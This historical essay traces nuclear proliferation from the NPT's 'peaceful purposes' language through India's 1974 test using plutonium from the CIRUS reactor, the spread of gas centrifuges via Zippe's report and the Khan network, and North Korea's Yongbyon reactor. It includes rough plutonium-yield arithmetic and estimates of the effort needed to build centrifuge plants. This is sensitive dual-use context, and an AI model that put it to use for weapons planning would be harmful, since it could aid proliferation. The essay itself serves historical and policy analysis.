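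Article IV sets a limit of "peaceful purposes", which describes an intention, and does not mention enrichment, reprocessing or any other particular activity. In July 1968 William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told senators that, as Washington understood the treaty, enrichment and the stockpiling of fissile material for a peaceful programme would not break it if they were under safeguards. Evidence that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive, he said, would point to a violation. On this reading, a country could come as close to a weapon as it liked as long as its stated purpose remained credible. Wohlstetter described this position eight years later.

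Some scientists were considering a middle course. Pugwash's *Control of Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy with particular reference to non-proliferation* (1968), the programme for a meeting on arms control, included a possible agreement among reactor exporters to sell only to countries that undertook to sell all the plutonium produced to an international organisation, with some arrangement for buying it back. Nations would have kept their reactors, but a government that later decided to build weapons would have had no stock of plutonium to use. The NPT contained no such condition, and exporters began to tighten their rules seriously only after India's nuclear test in 1974.

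### What cooperation obtained in return

Atoms for Peace should be judged against the realistic alternative, a collection of national programmes with no common inspection, because the 1946 plan was no longer on offer. Good evidence supports Hall's belief that other suppliers would step in. After the Suez crisis of 1956, France decided to provide Israel with a reactor and reprocessing technology. In 1963 South Africa agreed to sell France a large amount of uranium without safeguards. The Soviet Union asked the countries it helped only for a promise of peaceful use and the return of used fuel. Requiring the fuel's return was in one respect stricter than American inspection, because it removed the plutonium from the country.

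American influence helped make inspection normal. Britain copied the American provisions into its draft agreements, Canada began requiring safeguards in its uranium contracts, and the new European atomic community, Euratom, adopted almost the same inspection rights as the IAEA. At the 1956 conference on the IAEA's statute, Thailand proposed a clause, apparently inspired by Washington, allowing any government to request safeguards on its own activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government volunteering. The clause later became a legal basis for NPT inspections, which cover far more than the individual projects the agency's founders had in mind.

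In April 1957 the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission reported that they had negotiated 43 agreements with other countries, some of which had separate ones for research and power, and that no inspections had yet taken place. There was little to inspect, because the United States had not yet shipped large amounts of enriched uranium to any one country. But the report warned that the plutonium made in exported reactors might now be as great a problem as the material sent abroad, and that India seemed determined to avoid safeguards.

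The argument that denial would fail was also stronger for some countries than for others. The Soviet Union and Britain had built bombs despite American secrecy, so opening the files made little difference to them. Knapp was worried about smaller countries, and his low cost estimates depended on information that governments had only recently published. Officials also kept using secrecy where they thought it still worked. In 1960 the AEC adopted a classification guide for the gas centrifuge, a newer enrichment method, after coordinating its policy with Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany.

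## How did a research reactor supply India's 1974 test?

India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had given India as development aid and that used American heavy water. India had promised both suppliers that it would use their help only for peaceful purposes. After the explosion, it maintained that it had kept the promise.

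### A reactor with the fuel terms left open

Canada and India signed their agreement on 28 April 1956, before the IAEA existed. According to the summary in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would provide a reactor of its NRX type under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme, and pay the external costs of designing and manufacturing it. India would provide the site, labour and local materials. The agreement restricted the reactor to peaceful purposes. It left the fuel supply for the two governments to settle before the reactor was ready to operate.

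The NRX design burned natural uranium, which can sustain a chain reaction only if something slows the neutrons without absorbing many of them. Heavy water, which contains a heavier isotope of hydrogen, does this well. According to the historian Anderson in *Slow Release*, Canada had already committed most of its own supply, so it quietly turned to the United States, which provided almost 20 tonnes. AEC minutes record the commissioners' decision that selling India 11 short tons, on top of the 10 they had already authorised, was "in the interest of the national security". The reactor, at first called CIR, became CIRUS once it had American heavy water. It started up in 1960 and reached full power in 1963.

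By 1960 Canada was in a poor position to bargain over the fuel. In April Harry Williamson, of the Canadian embassy in Washington, showed an American official a letter from Canada's high commissioner to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru. The official could not keep a copy, but he recorded the terms in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960). Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India would use them and the plutonium they produced only for peaceful purposes. India's own atomic energy commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit, but the two governments would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, even though, according to the letter itself, nobody could distinguish it from plutonium made by Indian fuel in the same reactor.

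The American told Williamson he thought Canada had no safeguards at all. Williamson, speaking off the record, also disliked the terms. He said Lorne Gray, the head of Canada's state nuclear company, had negotiated the original deal with Homi Bhabha before the Canadian foreign ministry knew of it. By the time safeguards became an issue, he said, Canada was too "enmeshed" to hold out for more. Three days later he added that without an agreement India would have finished the reactor alone and loaded it entirely with Indian fuel. Canadian officials feared that the reactor would then fail and damage Canada's prestige.

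This fear suggests that India still needed Canadian engineers and fuel for a reliable start, so Canada may have had more influence than it used. But the American terms were hardly stricter. The heavy-water contract, signed six weeks before the conversation with Williamson, prohibited resale and limited the water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", but did not define a peaceful purpose.

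### How much plutonium could it make?

CIRUS had a thermal power of 40 megawatts. A reactor of this kind makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for every megawatt of heat it produces for a day, so CIRUS would make about 13 kilograms in a year if it ran continuously at full power. It would make about 6.6 kilograms a year at 50 per cent of capacity, which is also the lower figure given by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, and about 10.5 kilograms at 80 per cent. At those rates, CIRUS could make one significant quantity (8 kilograms) in nine to fifteen months.

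After the test, Canadian officials told the American embassy in Ottawa that India should have 50 to 100 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium from the reactor, or six to twelve significant quantities, according to a cable to the State Department (1974). The official who made the estimate thought the true figure was near the top of the range or above it. The estimate fits the calculation above, by which ten years at 50 to 80 per cent of capacity would give 66 to 105 kilograms.

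The 1946 consultants were willing to overlook an installation that produced material slowly relative to the amount a weapon needs. CIRUS was far too large to qualify, but a one-megawatt reactor of the same design might have. Running at 80 per cent of capacity, it would take about 30 years to make 8 kilograms of plutonium.

The reactor would still have passed a rule that covered only its fresh fuel, because natural uranium contains too little uranium-235 to be used as an explosive. American officials had such a rule in mind when they planned to help other countries build small reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*, a draft from the 1950s, notes that the National Security Council required that the fissile material in these reactors not be of weapons quality. This is a sensible precaution against theft or diversion of fresh fuel, but it does not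 address the plutonium that forms while the fuel is in use.

Barnard and colleagues had considered both the fuel and the product, and listed reactors for making plutonium as dangerous. In another passage, which Atomic Archive reproduces, they suggested that large plutonium plants might be the most dangerous operations of all. They knew that natural uranium could yield plutonium, because the wartime reactors at Hanford had used it to make the plutonium for the first bombs. Under their plan, only the international authority could have run a reactor like CIRUS.

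The name "research reactor" made this easy to miss. The consultants had used the idea for much smaller machines on denatured fuel. By the time Canada made its offer, the term described what a reactor was for. CIRUS supplied neutrons for experiments and isotope production and generated no electricity, so it qualified whatever its size. (Canada later sold Taiwan a reactor of the same type.)

### A separation plant without a civilian customer

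In May 1964, as India's reprocessing plant beside the reactor at Trombay was starting up, Thomas Hughes, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, could find no clear technical reason for it (*Indian Nuclear Weapons Development*, 1964). India would have no reactor that burned plutonium before the end of the decade, and it could buy the small amounts of plutonium it needed for research cheaply elsewhere. The United States would probably reprocess the fuel from India's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur.

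The plant cost about $7.5 million, fifteen times Harold Knapp's 1955 estimate for a basic separation plant. Hughes still considered this a small price for a prestigious installation. He thought national pride and India's dislike of foreign controls might have been the main motives for building it.

Hughes also had an intelligence report that the operators were changing the reactor's fuel every six months. The longer plutonium stays in a reactor, the more it accumulates isotopes that weapon designers prefer to avoid. Six months was unusually short for research and well suited to making weapons-grade plutonium, although Hughes allowed that the operators might just be training staff. He had seen no weapons laboratory and none of the specialised research he would have expected from a weapons programme.

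Hughes concluded that India had probably not decided to build a weapon, but that everything it had done was compatible with a decision to build one later. He thought India had already taken the first deliberate step, which was to have weapons-grade plutonium, or the capacity to make it, available on demand and outside safeguards. He was describing hedging, although he did not use the word. There was strong evidence that India had the capability, but the evidence that it wanted the capability for weapons was mostly the lack of another good reason.

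China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Bhabha then said that India could make one within 18 months if it wished. The Australian diplomat Plimsoll remarked in his report, *Savingram from Plimsoll to Department of External Affairs*, that Bhabha seemed to ignore the restriction of the Canadian plant to peaceful purposes.

### Six years of warnings

In June 1968 Canadian experts visiting CIRUS were unsettled by data showing that the operators had irradiated some of the fuel lightly enough to produce weapons-grade plutonium, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). They calculated that India could make up to 12 kilograms of it a year if the reactor ran at about 90 per cent of capacity.

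In September 1970, Pakistan was considering a United Nations resolution against peaceful nuclear explosives, which engineers hoped to use for excavation and mining. Indian leaders had spoken publicly of studying these devices. The State Department (1970) told its embassy in New Delhi that month that any such device could also serve as a weapon, and that using plutonium from CIRUS in one would not count as a peaceful use under the heavy-water contract. A month later, in the State Department's *GOI's PNE's Intentions* (1970), officials worried that India might adopt its own interpretation and later blame Washington for keeping silent.

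The United States therefore gave India a written warning in an aide-memoire on 16 November. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) notes that the warning named both CIRUS and the 1960 sale. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but were free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose. Both governments now knew that they interpreted the same words differently, and India continued to operate CIRUS.

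At about the same time, Canadian officials stopped receiving figures on India's plutonium production. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, warned India directly against using Canadian plutonium in any kind of nuclear device, according to Burr's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*.

Canadian officials disagreed about how close India was to a test. The American embassy in Ottawa reported in a cable of 7 March 1972 that Gray, who had negotiated the original deal, thought India would need three to four years to prepare one (State Department 1972). He saw "no chance" of a test while Indira Gandhi was prime minister and Homi Sethna ran the atomic energy commission. Other Canadian nuclear officials thought India would need no more than a year. The embassy's science attaché suspected that Sethna had misled Gray. Later that month, Canadian diplomats said that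 India was keeping its options open but could not prepare a test without giving some sign of its intentions.

State Department analysts had already concluded the opposite about secrecy, writing in January that India could test in an abandoned mine and that an effort to hide the preparations "may well succeed" because American agencies were giving the subject little attention. In August the combined intelligence agencies estimated that India could produce a device within a few days to a year of deciding to, and that the chances it had decided were "roughly even".

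Gandhi gave formal approval in September 1972, according to the historian George Perkovich, whom Burr quotes. The explosion came 20 months later, between the two Canadian estimates. Only about 60 to 75 scientists and engineers took part, and they wrote very little down. In 1973 an American scientist in Bombay found he could not meet key people or enter some laboratories, and suspected that India had decided to test. Few officials followed up. Four months before the explosion, the embassy in New Delhi thought an early test less likely than in previous years because the Indian economy was in trouble.

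An American intelligence post-mortem in July 1974 found that analysis of the Indian programme had declined during those 20 months. Each group of analysts may have assumed that another was looking for evidence of India's intentions. Nobody had asked the photographic specialists to examine satellite pictures taken for that purpose. The investigators found "no sense of urgency", and thought this might have reflected the attitude of policymakers. An interagency study proposing ways to discourage a test had gone to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, in September 1972, but it sat on his desk.

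The agencies had concentrated on India's capability and estimated it reasonably well, but they failed to learn when India would use it. Better intelligence might have given Washington a few months to protest, but by 1972 India already had the reactor, the separation plant and the plutonium.

### Was it a peaceful use?

Two hours after the explosion, India's foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, summoned the senior American diplomat in New Delhi, David Schneider. Schneider reported in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* that Singh said India had exploded a device more than 100 metres underground to keep up with peaceful technology for mining and earth-moving, and insisted that India remained committed to avoiding military uses. Schneider replied that the United States did not believe anyone could distinguish a peaceful explosion from a military one.

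India's case had some merit, because the agreements had not prohibited explosions and India had told the Americans before the test how it read them. On the day of the test, Schneider (1974) reviewed Indian officials' public statements on nuclear policy in *Indian Nuclear Explosion* and found "no dissimulation". *NPT@50*, from the New Delhi research institute IDSA, recounts that India had also defended a right to peaceful explosions during the NPT negotiations. India refused to sign the treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and denied other countries even peaceful nuclear explosives.

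Gandhi pressed this complaint when she met the American ambassador in June, shortly after China and France had set off larger explosions. She said India would support a ban on all nuclear tests if it applied to everyone, followed by a treaty to regulate and supervise peaceful explosions, according to the State Department's *Telegram 8150 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* (1974). Under such a treaty, a country would no longer have been the only judge of whether its own explosion was peaceful.

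The American answer became more awkward that summer, because the United States and the Soviet Union had just agreed to negotiate separate rules for their own peaceful explosions. Indian newspapers took this as an admission that such explosions were different from weapon tests. The State Department's *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* told diplomats to reply that the new rules would be used to check that countries with advanced arsenals did not use civil engineering projects to test improved weapons. The reply added that any explosion would increase the weapons capability of a country at an early stage of nuclear development, "regardless of motives or intentions".

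The Americans were right on the technical point, since a device that can move earth can also destroy a city. Like the 1946 consultants, they judged by capability, but they applied that standard after the event to an agreement about purposes. If capability was what mattered, they should have objected when Canada offered the reactor or when India built the separation plant.

Canada cut off almost all nuclear assistance. Its inspectors feared that Canadian power reactors would become known as a "do-it-yourself bomb kit". The American government was less willing to discuss its own part. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, publicly blamed a Canadian reactor without appropriate safeguards, in a remark quoted in Artistes pour la Paix's *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week* (2024). According to Anderson, American officials searched Washington for proof of the heavy-water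 delivery and eventually found it in a cupboard in their New Delhi embassy. The Atomic Energy Commission told Paul Leventhal, a Senate aide, that the United States had nothing to do with the reactor or the test, and it took him two years to establish that this was false.

More precise wording would have settled part of the dispute. The NPT forbids members without nuclear weapons from making "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, so a member could not have used India's argument. Exporters later wrote similar language into their contracts. Such wording closes the loophole for peaceful explosions but still allows countries to stockpile separated plutonium, which was Wohlstetter's worry.

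Burr notes that India's government made no basic decision to produce nuclear weapons until the 1980s. Singh may therefore have been telling the truth in 1974 about what his government planned, at least regarding an arsenal. An inspector who had known the leaders' intentions might have approved the programme, and India would still have ended up with a tested nuclear explosive.

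## How did the gas centrifuge spread?

India's bomb used plutonium, and foreign experts could visit the reactor that made it. In the 1940s, a uranium bomb looked even harder to prepare unnoticed. The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak and covered 44 acres under one roof. By 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. These figures come from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). He contrasts Oak Ridge with a plant that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built by the 1960s. It would have fit in a space the size of a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator, and enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year.

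The smaller plant would have used gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope moves towards the wall. The Manhattan Project had tried this method and abandoned it. By 2008 it was the main way of enriching uranium, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp reported in Physics Today that year, and only two diffusion plants remained.

The 1946 line covered the centrifuge, because Barnard and colleagues had classed all enrichment methods known at the time as dangerous. But they had expected enrichment plants to stay enormous, and a centrifuge plant can be small, which makes it much easier to hide.

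### An abandoned method

Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, separated the isotopes of chlorine in a centrifuge in 1934. The Manhattan Project at first preferred his approach. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that in 1941 the project gave centrifuge research nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion. According to the Nuclear Museum, the research faltered in 1942, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, pushed for more work on diffusion. Beams's machines could not run for long without breaking down, and the project dropped them in 1944.

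Wellerstein summarises Kemp's view that the fault was in Beams's design and that engineers of the time could have fixed it. Most of the eventual solutions dated from around 1900. The Manhattan Project had usually concentrated the work on each method in a single laboratory, so nobody was trying a different kind of centrifuge. After the war, American officials believed they had tested the centrifuge and found it impractical. Diffusion worked well enough that they had little reason to reconsider it.

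The Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on the centrifuge, including Max Steenbeck and the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe. Their early results were also discouraging. A returned prisoner told the CIA that one of the Germans did not expect industry ever to use centrifuges. But by the mid-1950s Steenbeck and Zippe had solved nearly all the mechanical problems with a few fairly simple changes that needed no special materials. The Soviet Union then built a large centrifuge industry. *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin, 2004) describes how it supplied uranium first for weapons and later for reactors.

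The Soviet authorities released Zippe in 1956, and American intelligence agents soon found him. Early in 1957 he described the Soviet work to the AEC in Washington. The AEC then recruited him to repeat it at Beams's university, where he worked in a small laboratory from 1958 to 1960.

### Why Zippe's work was public

Zippe's work at Virginia was unclassified. AEC policy allowed officials to classify centrifuge information only once the machines were good enough to make uranium-235 on a large scale, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). Zippe's small experimental machines were far from able to do this. There were also practical reasons for openness. As a foreigner, Zippe could not work in a classified field. He also recalled a contract for unlimited exchange of results between the university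 and Degussa, the German company developing his centrifuge commercially.

The rule would have protected a mature industrial process but left open the research that led to it. It resembled the quantity rule of 1946, under which plants with very small output need not count as dangerous. A limit on quantity makes more sense for material than for knowledge, because a gram of enriched uranium is useless for a bomb, while a laboratory with one reliable centrifuge can publish the design for others to copy in thousands.

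Zippe completed his final report in July 1960, a few months after AEC officials had decided that new centrifuge work should be secret. Copies went to scientists in the United States and abroad, and a federal clearinghouse for technical reports acquired one. Mahdi Obeidi, who later ran Iraq's centrifuge programme, said he got his copy from an Italian on the original distribution list. In 1965 a Swedish university asked the University of Virginia for the report. Virginia replied that it had run out of spare copies and suggested asking the AEC.

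### How long would other countries need?

In February 1960 Union Carbide, the company that ran Oak Ridge for the AEC, completed a secret study of whether other countries could make bombs with centrifuges. Its analysts concluded that a small hidden plant would "not be too difficult" to build. It would need about 4 megawatts of power, while a gaseous diffusion plant would need hundreds or perhaps thousands. It would also fit into a building of "modest dimensions" that outsiders would have trouble noticing, especially in an industrial country.

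The AEC's research director told other agencies that month that 20 countries could build a larger plant that would make enough material for about ten weapons a year. Commissioner John Floberg pointed out that some of these countries might only want fuel for reactors. The AEC's staff still judged the centrifuge a slightly more attractive route to a bomb than a plutonium reactor, partly because it needed less labour and uranium and was easier to hide.

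One centrifuge separates very little, so a plant must connect large numbers of them. There was still serious doubt that this would work, because the Union Carbide analysts had no indication that anyone had successfully run even two together. The AEC asked the company to try, and the work turned out to be a small engineering project. According to Kemp's account, which the National Security Archive quotes, no more than 15 people had a connected group working within 15 months. They had Zippe's results and Oak Ridge's experience to help them, so a team elsewhere might have taken longer.

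Union Carbide's 1960 study divided countries into three classes by their industry and education. Its analysts' revised estimates, from 1964, distinguish between countries that knew about American developments and those that did not.

| Class of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964, without American knowledge | 1964, with American knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
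| Intermediate | Brazil, Israel | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Little industry | Egypt | 8 years, with outside help | not possible alone | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

Based on the differences between the last two columns, secrecy could delay a country like Sweden by an estimated three years and one like Brazil by two. For the least industrial countries, which in 1964 included Pakistan, the decisive condition was foreign help.

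In *Nth Power Evaluation*, Levin, Powers and Von Halle (1964) were more doubtful than the 1960 analysts about what a country could do alone. They did not consider Zippe's original machine feasible even for a plant making enough material for one weapon a year. They also thought the unclassified literature did not contain the technology a country would need to do better. An intermediate country that wanted a few bombs in secret would therefore find plutonium a safer choice, because governments had published so much about how to make it.

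The cost was also high for a poor country. One of the more practical designs would have required $43.5 million to build a small facility and $4.5 million a year to run it, although better machines might cut these costs by as much as three-quarters. (In 2014 Kemp thought a plant for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million, without any adjustment for half a century of inflation.)

Levin and colleagues thought that adequate inspection of uranium imports would probably prevent a country without its own ore from supplying a secret plant. The 1946 consultants had put control of uranium first for a similar reason. By 1964, however, no authority controlled the world's uranium, and a country with its own mines could avoid import inspections.

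### The secrecy agreement

American officials opposed centrifuge sales before they had a general policy on them. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three machines from a West German company. The State Department judged the sale "contrary to U.S. interests", and the Allied authorities, who still controlled such exports, refused permission. Brazil got its centrifuges a few years later, once West Germany could make its own export decisions. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, notes that they were so weak that they would have needed many years to make enough material for a bomb.

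Zippe's progress made the question more urgent. German and Dutch scientists were working openly, and the AEC thought West Germany had the most complete programme in the world. Secrecy in the United States alone would have restricted American scientists without stopping anyone else. In March 1960 Christian Herter, the secretary of state, raised the problem with the West German foreign minister, who promised to stop exports.

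Classifying the research was harder for the Germans to accept. West Germany had promised its neighbours not to make nuclear weapons, and secret enrichment work would look like a breach. Karl Carstens, a senior official in Bonn, suggested that scientists might restrain themselves instead. Openness helped reassure West Germany's neighbours, but it also made the technology available to everyone else.

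Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, foresaw these suspicions. He also expected German companies to suspect that Washington wanted to keep its monopoly on reactor fuel. He proposed either an enrichment plant under international control or development by Euratom. The international plant would have been close to what the 1946 consultants wanted for all enrichment. But Herter and the AEC had already chosen secrecy.

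In July 1960 an American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London. To their surprise, German officials agreed fairly readily that new centrifuge work should be secret, provided the British and Dutch did the same. Under German law, Bonn could not classify information that other countries left open. The West German government announced its decision in October, and the Dutch followed early in 1961. Britain and the United States were already classifying their work. The four governments' unwritten understanding became known as the "gentlemen's agreement".

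The agreement covered only improvements. Charles Sullivan, who led the American team, told a congressional committee that the aim was to classify "any further developments". British experts had warned him in London that publications might already be enough to build a plant that made bomb material, though not economically. Jacob Kistemaker, the head of the Dutch programme, thought that unpublished know-how might still be the key. Wilhelm Groth, a leading German centrifuge scientist, thought secrecy was a "bit late" and might be only marginally useful in preventing the spread of weapons.

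John McCone, the chairman of the AEC, told Herter that controls could work only for a while. He told the committee that it might be almost impossible to control the secret because an industrial country such as Switzerland could develop centrifuges if it chose. But he thought secrecy was "worth trying". He also suggested flooding the market with cheap American reactor fuel so that other countries had less reason to enter the business. This might have worked on companies, but a government that wanted a bomb would not have cared much about the price of fuel.

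The negotiations drew attention to the centrifuge. In August a trade magazine published an accurate account of the confidential talks, and front-page newspaper stories followed in October. Time's *Atoms at Retail* said that Mao, Castro or Nasser might soon have a bomb, and that no expert believed regulation could take back knowledge already so widespread.

The governments kept their later work within a small group. No more than about 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge secrets by the end of 1966, while some 20,000 had them for gaseous diffusion. An AEC task force supported the restrictions around January 1967 but acknowledged that a country might make "significant progress" from unclassified information alone. The agreement could therefore delay the spread of advanced machines but not stop a determined country from building simpler ones.

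### Urenco and the Khan network

The United States had restarted its own programme partly because it feared losing control of the Western market for enrichment. According to Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, the country led the world in machine performance for the next 25 years but failed to turn its designs into a commercial business. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands succeeded commercially with Urenco, a consortium they formed to enrich uranium for power reactors.

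Commercial success made the centrifuge difficult to restrict. It was the cheapest way to make reactor fuel, so governments could not reasonably ask the industry to give it up. A country with reactors, or even plans for them, could say it wanted its own plant for a reliable fuel supply. According to Physics Today, a plant built to supply one commercial reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

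India's 1974 test prompted Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for Urenco in the Netherlands, to help his country develop a bomb. He copied centrifuge blueprints and took them to Pakistan, about 15 years after the secrecy agreement. The blueprints were not enough to build centrifuges, so his organisation secretly bought equipment abroad, much of which also had ordinary industrial uses. Within a few years it set up an enrichment plant at Kahuta, which later produced the material for Pakistan's first bomb. The United States and its allies tried to slow the programme, but the National Security Archive calls this a "half-hearted effort" because Cold War priorities came first.

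Khan's organisation then became a supplier. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 and later built its own enrichment programme. Iraq refused an offer from Khan because it feared a trap. It instead got help from several German engineers and built a modified version of an old Urenco design, which it tested shortly before the 1991 Gulf War.

Libya bought from Khan as well. American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that he was shipping technology there, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship, the BBC China, after tracking its cargo from the factory. Libya agreed to dismantle its programme and sent most of the equipment to the United States. North Korea also obtained centrifuge technology from Khan, though its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium. It chose a better Pakistani design than Iran and Libya had and was probably making the parts itself by 2009.

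### Was foreign help necessary?

After studying centrifuge development in twenty countries, Kemp (2014) concluded in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could build the basic machine of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. He disagreed with the view, suggested by the Khan affair, that secrecy failed because of a thief and his customers and that better security and export controls might have saved it. His evidence included interviews with technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

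According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with only minimal technical and human resources, which he thought many or most developing countries could now match. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives a slightly different count, reporting that thirteen of the twenty countries in the study had no outside help (Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*). Kemp attributes the spread to improvements in ordinary industry, since the machine itself stayed much the same. By the 1980s, many workshops could do work that had been close to the limits of engineering in the 1950s.

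In 2017 Kemp studied the centrifuge in nine latent states, none of which is known to have pursued weapons immediately. He traced much of the public information back to Zippe's report, which had also been the basis of the British programme. Australia's effort began with a chemical engineer and a mechanical engineer, and never had more than six researchers working on the centrifuge in its first three years.

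These cases count against the 1964 judgement that the technology was missing from the open literature. Levin and colleagues may have been right that Zippe's original machine was too weak for a useful plant, but engineers elsewhere used it as a starting point and improved it themselves. Secrecy about advanced designs did not stop countries from building simpler machines that could enrich uranium for weapons.

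*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on illicit trade and export controls, takes the contrary view, based on the countries that have caused most concern. It argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the skills to make centrifuges themselves and relied on illicit and questionable procurement abroad. All four governments did seek designs or parts from foreigners, but this does not prove that they had no alternative. A government in a hurry may buy a design even if its own engineers could eventually produce one.

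Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, goes further and argues that buying from Khan slowed his customers down. He writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the stolen plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and that Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistani engineers had been planning a simpler centrifuge but gave it up for Khan's, which forced them to change the rest of their enrichment plans. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries developing simple machines on their own took two on average. Libya and Iran inherited the same difficult design, along with used and broken parts. The network also exposed its customers, because they all ordered the same components. Once intelligence agencies recognised these components, they could follow shipments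 and sabotage equipment.

The comparison of six years with two is weaker than it looks. Montgomery acknowledges that governments seeking help are often the least able to use it, so Pakistan might have been slower than Australia or Sweden with any design. The two-year average also covers only the development of a centrifuge. It is not comparable with Union Carbide's estimates of five to nine years, because building a plant and producing enough material for a bomb take longer. And Pakistan did get its bomb with the stolen design. Theft still plausibly delayed Pakistan, because its engineers gave up simpler work already under way. It would be much harder to show that Libya could have managed without Khan.

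The larger difficulty is that the two sides mostly describe different countries. The states that built centrifuges alone include Italy and Sweden, which had capable industries and did not go on to make weapons. Those that bought from Khan wanted a quick result and often had weaker institutions. No one can observe how Libya would have done with Zippe's report and a patient research team, or how quickly Sweden would have built a bomb with Khan's help. The cases show that a country with moderate industrial skills did not need foreign help, but they don't show whether every government could do the same, so Kemp's phrase "nearly all states" is a reasonable extrapolation, not a direct finding.

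Access to technology also explains less than either side's examples might suggest. All dedicated weapons programmes that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Later programmes have generally taken longer and failed more often, even though information and machine tools became easier to obtain. Kemp accepts that a state must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not.

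Kemp thought that governments had come to rely too heavily on export controls and should do more about the reasons states want weapons, but he did not conclude that they should abolish the controls. Controls still make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges, and they add to the problems of a badly run programme. They also force a country to work out for itself what it might otherwise buy, which gives other governments time. But a country that can build the basic machine from public information and ordinary parts may never place the kind of suspicious foreign order that exposed Khan's customers.

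## What did North Korea and Iran do with programmes they called peaceful?

North Korea and Iran promised under the NPT to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes, and both later bought centrifuge technology from the Khan network. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Iran has stayed in the treaty and has never tested a nuclear device, but by June 2025 it had enough near-weapons-grade uranium for about ten bombs. Israel and the United States then bombed its plants, and the IAEA has been unable to establish where the uranium is.

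North Korea and Iran both built plants that the 1946 report would have reserved for an international authority but that the NPT allowed for peaceful purposes. In both cases, other governments stopped believing that the purpose was peaceful and then had difficulty deciding what to do.

### The reactor at Yongbyon

The Soviet Union supplied North Korea's first research reactor, which started up at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, in the 1960s. Around 1980, North Korean engineers began building a larger reactor there on their own. It burned natural uranium and used graphite to slow the neutrons, much like Calder Hall, a British plant whose basic design had been public since the 1950s. Britain had built Calder Hall to make both electricity and plutonium for weapons. The design was a sensible choice for either purpose in a country that had uranium but could not enrich it.

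The reactor began running in 1986. It could generate only about 5 megawatts of electricity, but it produced around 25 megawatts of heat, more than half as much as CIRUS. By the same rule of thumb, it could make up to 8 kilograms of plutonium, or one significant quantity, if it ran continuously at full power for a year.

American satellites had photographed the construction site at Yongbyon by 1982. Analysts at first thought the building was a research reactor of little use to a weapons programme. Later pictures showed craters left by high-explosive tests, and then a very long building that analysts eventually recognised as a reprocessing plant. In 1988 the CIA still had no firm evidence that North Korea had decided to build a weapon. By 1989, when the story reached the newspapers, the US government regarded Yongbyon as a probable source of bomb material.

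North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, largely because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of supplying power reactors, which it never delivered. The treaty allowed 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. The IAEA lost some of this time by sending the wrong draft, and North Korea then refused to sign while American nuclear weapons remained in South Korea. The agreement took effect only in April 1992, so the reactor ran for about six years without inspection, although North Korea was a party to the treaty throughout.

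That year the two Koreas also promised each other not to own any enrichment or reprocessing plants. The promise was closer to the 1946 line than the NPT was, because it banned both types of plant whatever their purpose. But the two governments never agreed on how to inspect each other, and North Korea kept its reprocessing plant.

### The 1992 discrepancy

North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly a hundredth of a significant quantity, in one experiment in 1990. It called its reprocessing plant a radiochemical laboratory.

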